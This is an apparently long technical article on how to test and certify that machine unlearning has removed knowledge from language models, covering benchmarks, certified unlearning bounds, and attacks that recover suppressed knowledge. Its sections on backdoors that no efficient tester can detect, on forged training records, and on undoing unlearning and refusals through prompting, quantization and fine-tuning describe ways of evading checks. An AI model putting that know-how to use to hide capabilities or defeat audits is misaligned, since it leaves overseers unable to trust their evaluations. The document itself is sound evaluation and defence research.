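Two other common benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, deal with privacy and copyright. Unlike WMDP, they supply a reference model. TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers take a model fine-tuned on all the pairs and try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of those authors. The reference model had the same fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten. MUSE does the same with real text. In one version, a model must forget 889 BBC news articles, and in the other, four of the seven Harry Potter books. MUSE tests whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content.

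Without a reference model, a tester can mistake good guesses for leaks, as a TOFU example from Shkabrii and colleagues shows. Of the 40 questions about the two authors in the smallest forget set, the original model answered 23 exactly as in its training data. The first two of the 23 asked for an author's gender and birthplace, and the reference model, which had never seen any of that author's data, got both right. The author's name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the reference model probably guessed both answers from the name.

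The third question asked what the author's parents did for a living. In the training data, the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The reference model answered that they were a doctor and a military officer. Gu and colleagues would count a confident invention like this as dishonest, but the network that produced it satisfies the influence claim by construction. So neither an invented answer nor "I don't know" is enough to establish whether unlearning worked.

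Over all 40 questions, the reference model's answers contained about 41 percent of the words in the correct answers, a score of 0.408. The unlearned model that came closest scored 0.417. That is almost exactly what ignorance would produce, but without the reference for comparison it would look like a poor result, since more than two-fifths of the expected words are still there. Zero would be the wrong target because a network can reach it by returning empty answers, as the paper's method mostly did at a higher strength on a larger TOFU forget set.

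Even with a reference model, the result can depend on what is tested. On the MUSE news articles, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues produced a model that reproduced the text no better than the reference model did, while keeping 91 percent of the original model's usefulness. But when they tested the model with questions about the facts in the articles, every method they tried lost at least a third of that usefulness in matching the reference. A publisher worried about copying might accept the first result, but someone protecting a secret would care whether the model could still answer questions about it.

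TOFU and MUSE can include a reference model trained without the forget set because their makers added the knowledge by fine-tuning, which takes little compute to repeat. Zephyr-7B learned its hazardous biology during general training, and nobody has retrained it without that material. Researchers use a score of 25 percent as a substitute, with the faults already described. *Deep Ignorance* produced a closer equivalent by filtering the data before training its models from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each.

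### What the scores are good for

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that WMDP, TOFU and MUSE all assume a passive tester, who asks questions and observes the output. An attacker would do more. Diamant and colleagues found that methods with nearly the same score on direct questions could differ widely in how much knowledge deliberate extraction recovered. Li and colleagues reported that fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity knowledge that their own method, RMU, had suppressed, and acknowledged that it does not address such relearning in models with public weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that the common benchmarks measure suppressed behavior well but do not certify removal.

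Within those limits, these tests are useful for comparing methods, since researchers test every method on the same model, with the same questions and the same test of general ability. But the ranking can change with the settings researchers choose. Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 combinations of settings to compare the whole range of trade-offs each method offers between forgetting and usefulness. Reporting only one setting per method gives a much weaker comparison.

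Benchmarks are most reliable when a method plainly fails. In the original WMDP experiments, an older method called LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score only from 63.7 to 59.5 percent, while cutting its MMLU score from 58.1 to 44.7. Disputes over answer lengths or reference models would not change the conclusion that LLMU failed. A certifier could run such a test in minutes and reject the network before trying anything harder.

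## Can the absence of knowledge be proved mathematically?

One prompt that produces the merrowite recipe is enough to disprove the claim that a network does not disclose it. Proving that claim by testing would require trying every possible prompt. Proving that the recipe cannot be recovered would also require trying every change to the weights that an attacker has the resources to make.

The number of prompts alone makes it impossible to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, different prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26 of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but testers can't ignore them because an attacker could use them.

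A proof can cover a very large number of cases without checking each one. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even because all even numbers share a simple structure. Researchers have found no comparable structure in the weights of a large language model that would let them prove what it can or cannot be made to reveal. Existing proofs instead concern the process that produced the network.

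Retraining without the forget set is the simplest exact method. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another, called SISA, that takes less computation. Developers divide the training data into separate parts, train a sub-network on each part and combine the results. To remove a document, they retrain only the sub-network that used it. SISA is just as exact as full retraining, but developers must adopt it before training, and dividing the data usually makes the combined network worse.

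### What certified unlearning guarantees

Certified unlearning replaces exactness with a bound. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define it by comparing two random processes. One trains a network on all the data and then unlearns the forget set. The other, the reference process, never uses the forget set. Let S be any set of possible networks. The unlearning is certified at (ε, δ) if, for every S and every forget set,

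P(unlearned network is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference network is in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two networks exchanged. In words, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely after unlearning as it would have been without the forget set, apart from a small extra probability δ. The number e is about 2.718. If ε and δ are both zero, the two processes are identical and the unlearning is exact. The inequality comes from differential privacy, a way to publish results computed from personal data while limiting what they reveal about any one person.

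The bound covers attacks because S can be any set of networks, including the set from which a given attack extracts the recipe. The inequality therefore limits that attack's chance of success, whether it sends 10,000 prompts, fine-tunes the network for a month, or uses a technique that nobody has invented yet. If the attack makes random choices, the same limit applies to its chance of success averaged over those choices. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) relies on this property, known as post-processing, which means that nothing anyone later does to the network can weaken the guarantee. The exception is an attacker who has something else derived from the forget set, such as a copy of the network from before the unlearning.

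Suppose an attack extracts the merrowite recipe from a reference network with probability 0.001, perhaps by a lucky guess. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, its probability of success against the unlearned network is at most

2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0027.

The limit rises quickly with ε, from about 0.15 at ε = 5 to more than 1 at ε = 7, where it excludes nothing.

Testing could not give a comparison that holds for every future attack. But the comparison is relative, so someone still has to establish that the reference network's figure is 0.001. That requires training reference networks and then attacking them, and unlearning was meant to avoid this training. The figure also depends on the attack, so it will rise as attackers improve, even though ε and δ stay the same.

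### Erasing influence with noise

Koloskova and colleagues obtain the guarantee by adding random noise during fine-tuning. They start from the trained network and, if necessary, shrink its weights so that their overall size is at most a limit C₀. They then repeat the step

new weights = old weights − γ × (clipped gradient + λ × old weights) + noise.

The gradient, calculated from the retained data only, gives the direction in which to change the weights. Clipping limits its length to C₁. The learning rate γ sets the step size, and λ pulls the weights toward zero. The noise is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ².

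To see why this works, imagine applying the same procedure to a network retrained without the forget set, which is the reference process here. After shrinking, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Clipping limits how much farther apart the gradients can push them, and each round of noise blurs the difference that remains. When λ is zero, T steps are enough for an (ε, δ) guarantee if

σ² = 9 × log(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² ÷ (ε²T).

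Halving ε quadruples the variance of the noise. The noise damages the network, so the researchers then fine-tune it on the retained data in the ordinary way. Because of the post-processing property, this fine-tuning does not weaken the guarantee.

The proof makes few assumptions. It holds however the developer trained the original network. Unlike most earlier proofs, it does not require a convex loss, meaning a measure of error that forms a single valley, which neural networks do not have. It does require the developer to have the retained data and to know exactly which items belong to the forget set.

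The experiments used image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, a random tenth of the data as the forget set, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the noisy phase reduced accuracy to almost nothing. The network then needed 10 passes through the data to reach 40 percent accuracy and 23 to reach 50 percent, compared with 18 and 30 passes when retraining from scratch.

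Koloskova and colleagues also tested a larger network, ResNet-18, which other researchers had trained on public images. They froze most of it, trained three new layers on top, and unlearned only those layers. The guarantee still covers the whole network, because the frozen part was never trained on the forget set. A developer who adds secret documents to a public model could use the same arrangement. However, the method saved little training in this test. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it took 32 passes to reach 60 percent accuracy, and retraining took 34.

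### From 20,000 weights to billions

The largest version of Chandler, the US weapons laboratories' prototype, has 70 billion weights, 3.5 million times as many as the larger of the two small classifiers. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as networks grow. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) report difficulty even with ViT-Tiny, an image network that is small by current standards. When they applied the method, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

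This happens because every weight receives noise at every step. The length of the noise is about σ times the square root of the number of weights, while clipping limits the useful part of the step to a fixed length. At the same σ, the noise would be almost 1,900 times as long for a model with 70 billion weights as for one with 20,000.

Dolgova and Stich reduce the loss of accuracy by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. They also replace the worst-case limit C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained networks. This greatly reduced the loss in their image tests, but the certificate now holds only if the estimate is right. They stress that the noise requirement comes from this method of proof, so a different proof might require less noise.

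They also identify a difficulty that better noise schedules will not remove. The original guarantee holds for any starting point, including a network with random weights. If the procedure turned a trained network into a good unlearned one in far fewer steps than retraining takes, the guarantee would imply that it does nearly as well from random weights, so it would itself be a faster way to retrain. A guarantee of this kind therefore cannot ensure both a good network and a large saving over the fastest possible retraining. The savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured are consistent with this, since they compared their method with one particular way of retraining, which need not be the fastest.

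Assumptions matter as much as scale, because a proof's guarantee may not hold for a network that violates them. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several methods on a small CIFAR-100 classifier by having an auditor guess which batches of data the network had learned and then unlearned, and which it had never used. More accurate guesses imply a larger ε. One method had a proof that assumed a convex loss, and the audit showed that its true ε on this network was at least 142.5, a worse result than that of any method with no guarantee. The audit found no evidence against the clipping method of Koloskova and colleagues, but it also found none when the promised guarantee was weakened to ε = 100,000, so passing the audit is only weak evidence in a method's favor.

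Developers of large language models mostly use methods that need less computation and work from the forget set alone. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that such methods could ever be guaranteed, in general, to match a retrained network. They prove that two copies of a simple linear model, trained on the same data in a different order, move apart exponentially fast under gradient ascent, so at most one can stay close to the retrained model. In experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion weights, the order of training also changed the result, and forgetting was generally slowest when the forget set had come last. If that is also true of factual documents, adding classified files to a finished commercial model would generally make them slower to remove. The argument does not apply to certified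 methods, which also use the retained data.

### Knowledge that survives a perfect guarantee

Even a certified method that worked at full scale would bound only the influence of the listed data. Suppose the retained data includes the trade magazine with the merrowite recipe, so the reference network gives the recipe 95 percent of the time and omits it 5 percent of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearned network can omit it at most 2.718 × 5 percent of the time, or about 14 percent, so the certificate guarantees that the network gives the recipe at least 86 percent of the time.

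A capable network can also work out facts that no retained document states. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) prompted an image generator trained only on openly licensed images for SpongeBob SquarePants and got recognizable pictures of him. The example assumes that none of the training images showed him. They also cite language models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels but could still infer much of the content from sources such as Wikipedia.

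In another of their examples, retraining an image classifier without certain photographs reduced its accuracy on them from 84 to 33 percent. But when the classifier returned a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer, the set contained the right label almost as often as before. Retraining had lowered the network's confidence in the right label without ruling it out, so an attacker able to check a few candidates might still find it.

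This limits any certificate based on a list of documents. If the reference network can derive the recipe from general metallurgy, the inequality allows the unlearned network to do so too. The better networks become at reasoning, the more they can derive from the same retained data. A guarantee with the same ε and δ could therefore be informative for a weak network and nearly worthless for a strong one.

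Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that certificates should instead bound outputs, for example by stating that a system reveals private information at most 1 percent of the time. Knowledge from any source would then count against the network, which is what the owner of a secret wants. But such a bound is based on a sample of questions and assumes that later questions resemble the sample. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail when someone deliberately probes for the forgotten material.

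They also object that two networks with similar weights can behave very differently. In their tests, flipping the signs of some first-layer weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier, changed the weights by at most 2 percent overall but reduced accuracy by almost 20 percent. This is a good argument against methods that only bring the weights close to those of a retrained network. It is a weaker argument against an (ε, δ) guarantee, which bounds the probability of every behavior relative to the reference process.

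An issuer could try to close the gap by adding the trade magazine, and everything else that helps a network derive the recipe, to the forget set, but for some methods a larger forget set weakens the guarantee. Koloskova and colleagues consider networks trained from the start with differential privacy, which protects each record. A guarantee of (ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, k × e^(kε) × δ) for k records. If ε is 1 for one merrowite report, it is 40 for all forty, and the factor e^(kε) is more than 10^17.

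Other methods keep ε fixed by adding more noise. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) analyzes a method in which the noise variance grows with the square of the fraction of records removed, so removing ten times as many records requires a hundred times the variance. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) uses the term "deletion capacity" for the largest number of deletions a method can handle at a given ε and δ within a fixed tolerance.

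The noise formula of Koloskova and colleagues does not include the size of the forget set, because their clipping already allows for the worst case. But removing most of the data on a scientific field would leave little of it for repairing the network afterward. Their method is meant for removing particular training examples, and they distinguish it from attempts to remove a whole topic, which generally have no formal guarantees.

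### Why finished weights do not show which data produced them

An (ε, δ) guarantee describes a process, but a buyer or inspector receives one finished file. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) prove that nobody can determine from the file alone which data the network was trained on. This is because developers usually train networks in small steps, each based on the average gradient over a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average.

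The theorem assumes that a developer trains in this way, can choose the batch size, and can draw unlimited new examples from a source in which any particular example has probability zero. Under these assumptions, for any error tolerance above zero and almost every dataset, there are two finite datasets with no examples in common, one of which is larger than the original dataset and contains it. Either could have produced the same sequence of weights, to within the tolerance at each step. A dishonest developer could therefore leave a network unchanged and present a plausible training record that omits the forget set.

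Thudi and colleagues conclude that there is "no universally verifiable unlearning property of the weights". Even with a certified method, someone has to check that the developer ran it.

Researchers disagree about how easily a developer could exploit this in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors in existing forged records are often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences that appear when someone honestly repeats a calculation, so an inspector could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) accepts that exact forgery is unrealistic but examines more advanced attacks that would depend less on numerical precision. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a defense based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. It also adds checks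 against known kinds of forgery.

The theorem matters most when the developer may be lying. An honest developer can support an influence claim with accurate records, although outsiders still cannot confirm the claim from the weights. The theorem does not prevent a recovery claim, because whether an attacker can extract the recipe depends on the weights, and two identical files are equally safe regardless of the data that produced them.

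### Behavior that no efficient test can detect

Recovery claims face a different theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest developer who plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a network's output by slightly altering the input. Its two main theorems are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

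The first assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, then for every training procedure, a dishonest developer can produce a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by sending queries. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

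In the second theorem, the tester has all the weights and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. If they are, then for one simple type of network, with a single hidden layer built from random features, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that the tester cannot detect efficiently.

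The first theorem has a natural counterpart for language models, though neither theorem is about language models or stored facts. A dishonest developer might build a network that reveals the merrowite recipe only to someone who enters a secret key, and no feasible number of queries would expose it. It would therefore be unwise to certify a network from an untrusted source using queries alone. The second theorem is a weaker basis for conclusions about large language models, because it covers a much simpler kind of network and Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

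Neither theorem applies if the developer is honest, because nobody has planted anything, and neither shows that ordinary training hides facts this thoroughly by accident. But an honest issuer who builds on another organization's weights must also trust that organization. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can rebuild any network so that it behaves the same but ordinary gradient descent no longer changes it. Checking the training process, as Thudi and colleagues recommend, helps only if the check includes the random numbers used in training, because the backdoor in the second theorem requires tampering only with those numbers.

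## When does a failed attempt to extract knowledge count as evidence?

No one has yet proved a limit on what a large language model can reveal, so the evidence for a recovery claim has to come largely from people who try to extract the knowledge and fail. They may fail because the merrowite recipe is gone, or because they lacked access, money or skill, or tried the wrong attacks. A failed attempt is evidence that the recipe is gone only to the extent that the attempt would probably have succeeded if the recipe had been there.

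Failed attempts to extract knowledge are much stronger evidence when they come from adaptive red-teaming, in which testers have full information about the removal method and revise their attacks as they fail, than when they come from a fixed set of attacks. A developer can tune a method until every attack on a known list fails, but a real attacker needs only one that works and isn't on the list. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a network's internal activity, which withstood many automated attacks but failed against prompts written by hand. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rephrasing, or five examples in the prompt, could raise an unlearned network's accuracy more than tenfold. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues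 (2026), in *REBEL*, found that adaptive questioning recovers many supposedly forgotten facts that fixed questions miss, although their search program had access to the hidden answers, which may have inflated its success.

### What a clean result supports at each access level

A tester who can only send queries can support claims only about attackers with the same access, and how well supported those claims are depends on how hard the tester tries. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. A common unlearning method called NPO cut the model's score from about 50 percent to 14 percent. With five other questions and their answers in the prompt, the score rose to 51 percent, almost the same as for a network with no unlearning. A tester who used only plain questions would have reported a large reduction in knowledge.

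Testers who have access to a network's internal activity can adjust it as well as read it. *Deep Ignorance* tried this on networks whose training data had been filtered to remove most of the hazardous biology. The adjustment was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the network had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that it had taught the networks general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Failing to extract knowledge with this access rules out more than failing with queries alone. However, few real attackers have exactly this access, since anyone who can adjust a network's activity usually has its weights too.

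If a network's weights are published, only tests that change those weights can support a claim that it lacks specific knowledge. The simplest such change is four-bit quantization, which ordinary users apply without harmful intent to compress a network. It rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, point out that unlearning usually spreads small changes over billions of weights. They estimate that the typical change in Llama-3.1-8B is hundreds of times smaller than the gap between levels, so most weights round to the value they would have had without unlearning. A few weights close to a boundary round to a different level, which may be why quantization usually reverses unlearning only partially.

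The amount of knowledge that compression restores varies widely. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on hazardous biology from 76.3 to 26.0 percent, and compression brought it back up to 31.0. The largest reversal was on cybersecurity questions with Qwen-3-8B. A method called SimNPO had lowered its accuracy from 53.7 to 27.0 percent, and compression restored about half of the loss. Several other combinations of method and model showed no change or a slight further drop. An earlier study they cite reported recovery of up to 83 percent, while Sondej and colleagues found almost none when they compressed networks unlearned with two methods. Compression can therefore partly reverse unlearning, and testers have to check each network. Compressing a network takes few resources, so there is no good reason to certify a downloadable one without testing compressed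 copies.

### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

Retraining is usually the strongest attack available to someone with the weights, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If testers fine-tune a network on the merrowite recipe and it then outputs the recipe, they have learned nothing about whether the network already contained it. Retraining on general metallurgy is less obviously circular, but the new text might supply the missing facts or enough clues to infer them.

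Deeb and Roger avoid this by testing a network on facts that nobody could infer from the ones used to retrain it. Suppose the metals company has made its network unlearn the recipes for ten secret alloys, and the recipes follow no common rule. Testers retrain the network on eight of the recipes and ask for the other two. If it gives the right proportions, it must have retained them, because the eight recipes contain no information about the other two. The retraining works by undoing any general habit of withholding that the unlearning created.

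They also define complete removal mathematically. Take a question with two equally plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who studied the unlearned weights with unlimited skill would still have no better than an even chance of naming the year. Nobody can calculate this for a real network, so the retraining test serves as an approximation. High accuracy on the held-back facts shows that information remained, and accuracy near chance suggests, without proving it, that little did.

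Their experiments used mainly Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU. They divided each set of facts into five groups of 157 questions, retrained the unlearned network on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned network after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original network after the same retraining.

For facts that the network learned in its general training, such as the dates of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method that left other abilities mostly intact. But the rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original network scores 80 percent on four-option questions, a network that has lost all the tested knowledge will still score about 25 percent by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31 percent.

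As a control, Deeb and Roger invented birthdays for made-up people and ran the same retraining on a network that had never seen any of them. It scored at most 31.2 percent on the held-back birthdays, not far above chance, so the retraining was teaching it little or nothing about them. When they taught a network the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 percent, also close to chance. Facts added late may therefore be easier to remove for good than facts from general training, and tests that plant facts by fine-tuning may make a method look more thorough than it is. This result comes from only one dataset, and it does not contradict Yu and colleagues' finding, which was about how quickly networks forget, not whether the forgetting lasts.

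A failed recovery is more convincing if the same test has succeeded on a network known to contain hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger built one by training the first half of a network's layers on the birthdays and then applying unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35 percent, but retraining on some of them raised it to 83 percent on the rest. They warn that the test could miss facts that are hidden separately, for example in different layers. It also works poorly for skills such as programming, because practice on some tasks helps with others.

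The greatest difficulty for a certificate is finding enough independent facts. A company with one secret alloy recipe can't retrain the model on it without giving away the answer. It could retrain on the proportions and test on the temperature, but a metallurgist might infer one from the other. An agency with hundreds of classified facts is better placed, if its testers are cleared to see them.

### What would it cost to teach a network that never knew?

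Another approach is to measure how much retraining it takes before the knowledge appears. Deeb and Roger object that this number means little by itself, since nobody knows how many steps a network without the knowledge would need. A reference model supplies the comparison. Testers retrain both networks on the same text and calculate

head start = cost of teaching the reference model ÷ cost of restoring the knowledge in the unlearned network.

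If the reference model needs 2,000 steps to learn the merrowite recipe and the unlearned network needs 50, the head start is 40, and the unlearned network had kept a great deal of its knowledge of the recipe. A value near 1 means an attacker gains nothing by starting from this network. The test should use only retraining text that the attacker is likely to have. Anyone could teach either network the recipe from the company's own reports, but the reference model might never learn it from public metallurgy texts. In that case, the test is whether the unlearned network does better.

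*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to this comparison at a useful scale. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on all the data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped documents containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in the final stage. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. A less strict filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

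They then retrained the models on biology papers related to the removed material, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning it throughout. Safeguards added to already trained models, including versions of circuit breaking (which disrupts a network's activity on hazardous text), failed with less than a tenth as much retraining. A network that quickly regains what another is slow to learn from the same papers had probably kept much of it.

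A simpler test in the same study leads to a similar conclusion. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' answers on hazardous biology. The articles were unrelated to the subject, so the knowledge that returned must have been in the network already. Doshi and Cooper Stickland had earlier restored almost all of the performance of unlearned networks with unrelated data. This test needs neither a reference model nor a supply of independent secrets, so a certifier could run it on any network. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a method might hide knowledge well enough to withstand retraining on unrelated text but not retraining on biology.

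The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it. On 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, they did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied text together. These results don't contradict a claim that a network lacks specified facts, because the attacker had to provide them. They do matter to an owner who worries that the network will explain a stolen document to someone who couldn't otherwise understand it.

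### Why two studies of filtering seem to disagree

A study from October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, is less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 8 million to 3 billion weights on the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of text. They included viral proteins in the training data for some networks and left them out for others, then measured how well each network predicted the properties of viral and other proteins.

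In the largest network, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral datasets, and hardly changed it across 186 non-viral ones. Most of the drop came from one family of viruses. Larger networks lost more performance, but fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of it at every size and cost less than $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

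The two results are closer than they look. *Deep Ignorance* mainly compared filtering with other safeguards, and a safeguard can do ten times better than one that fails after a few hundred steps and still be cheap to defeat. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the full retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They trained for longer, looking for the point at which a filtered network catches up with an unfiltered one. The longest run in *Deep Ignorance* used about 13 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10^18 calculations), by the standard estimate of six calculations per weight per token. The largest protein network had less than half as many weights but needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs to recover in full. The language models might also have caught up with more training. The invented merrowite certificate assumes an attacker with $50,000 for computing, a thousand times the cost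 of the $50 run, but extra computing is of limited use once the attacker runs out of relevant text.

The kind of knowledge probably matters too. A protein network learns statistical patterns shared by many members of a virus family, so it can learn them from almost any sample of the family. A language model has to learn particular facts, and retraining helps only if the text contains them or something close to them. This difference would make protein knowledge easier to relearn, but neither study tests this directly.

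In both studies, retraining teaches the filtered network new material, because it never saw most of what was removed and has little to recover. The $80 is roughly the price of teaching viral proteins to a network that doesn't know them. No removal method could raise that price much, because the attacker has the data. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding suitable sequences, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the data is public. For a weapons secret or the merrowite recipe, finding the data would be the main obstacle. The low cost of retraining is therefore a strong argument against relying on filtering for public knowledge, but a weaker one when the knowledge is secret.

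The protein study also shows that the wrong comparison can exaggerate recovery. Fine-tuning the largest filtered network on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of its gap to the original unfiltered network on viral proteins. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered network, which remained substantially ahead. Testers should retrain every network in the same way, or they may mistake a general improvement for the return of specific knowledge.

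### A developer's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a well-funded version of such an attack before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch. The team fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They let it browse the web and used OpenAI's training methods, which were probably better than most attackers'.

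On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one scored above the human experts, so testing only the released version would have been misleading. But the fine-tuned model did worse on most of the other internal biology tests than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two scored about the same on average. Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

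This puts a ceiling on what the model can do, but does not show that it lacks the knowledge. A model below the ceiling can still contain many hazardous facts, and when it can browse the web, nobody can tell whether an answer came from its weights or a website. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of biological ability compared with a model trained without the halving. They acknowledge that they did not put the filtered documents back; doing so might have made the attack stronger.

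The cybersecurity result has another explanation besides missing knowledge. Many of the model's failures were general, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach. An attacker who ran the model with better software might avoid some of these failures without teaching it anything about cybersecurity. The most useful part of the test as a template for a certificate is its description of the attacker, which is more explicit than in most academic work.

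### Calling an attack adaptive does not make it strong

Sondej and colleagues developed RepSelect, a removal method that changes only the parts of a network's activity specific to the forget set. They reasoned that most methods alter features shared by hazardous and ordinary text, which an attacker's retraining most easily restores. On hazardous biology, Llama-3.1-8B treated with RepSelect gave each token of the correct answer an average probability of about 4 percent after retraining, compared with 15 percent for the best older method and 17 percent for a network with no unlearning.

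RepSelect was then tested against an "adaptive" attacker who knew how the method worked and concentrated on the part of the network it had changed. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the unwanted answer. The second target for each network is a tendency to give abusive answers about animals.

| Network and target | Before attack | Ordinary retraining | "Adaptive" attack |
|---|---|---|---|
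| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abusive answers | 12.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, abusive answers | 9.0 | 18.3 | 10.2 |

The adaptive attack recovered less than ordinary retraining in every case. A second adaptive design, which Sondej and colleagues tried on the Llama biology network, was also weaker. They conclude that knowing the defense gives an attacker no advantage. A safer conclusion is that these two designs were poor, because an attacker who knows the defense can still use ordinary retraining, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong. Reporting only the adaptive results would have made the abusive tendency look well suppressed.

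The ordinary retraining is therefore the better evidence for RepSelect, and its result for biology is encouraging. But the biology test used only 282 short texts, repeated ten times, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. The researchers made sure that the attack had stopped improving within those ten passes, which shows that it had gained all it could from those texts. An attacker with a large collection of biology papers might get further. The researchers invite others to design more varied adaptive attacks.

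### What a standard could require

These studies all retrain networks, but the resources they assume range from a few hundred sentences to more than a million dollars of computing. A standard could start by requiring a stated attack budget, as in the merrowite certificate. The budget's entry for data needs the most care, because it determines whether retraining can teach the network the secret. Barring all company documents, as that certificate does, would also rule out the test on held-back facts, so the entry might allow the recipes of the company's other alloys.

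The standard could also require a curve of recovery against spending, because a single score at the end of the budget doesn't show how recovery progressed. Testers would plot the best result any attack had achieved at each level of spending, on facts held back from retraining, and draw the same curve for a reference model. Two networks that both score 30 percent after $50,000 of computing may be very different if one reached that score after $100 and the other was still improving when the money ran out. The measurements have to be frequent enough to show this. Maiwald and colleagues scored their largest network at only four points during retraining, which is why their estimate of its recovery cost runs from $47 to $79.

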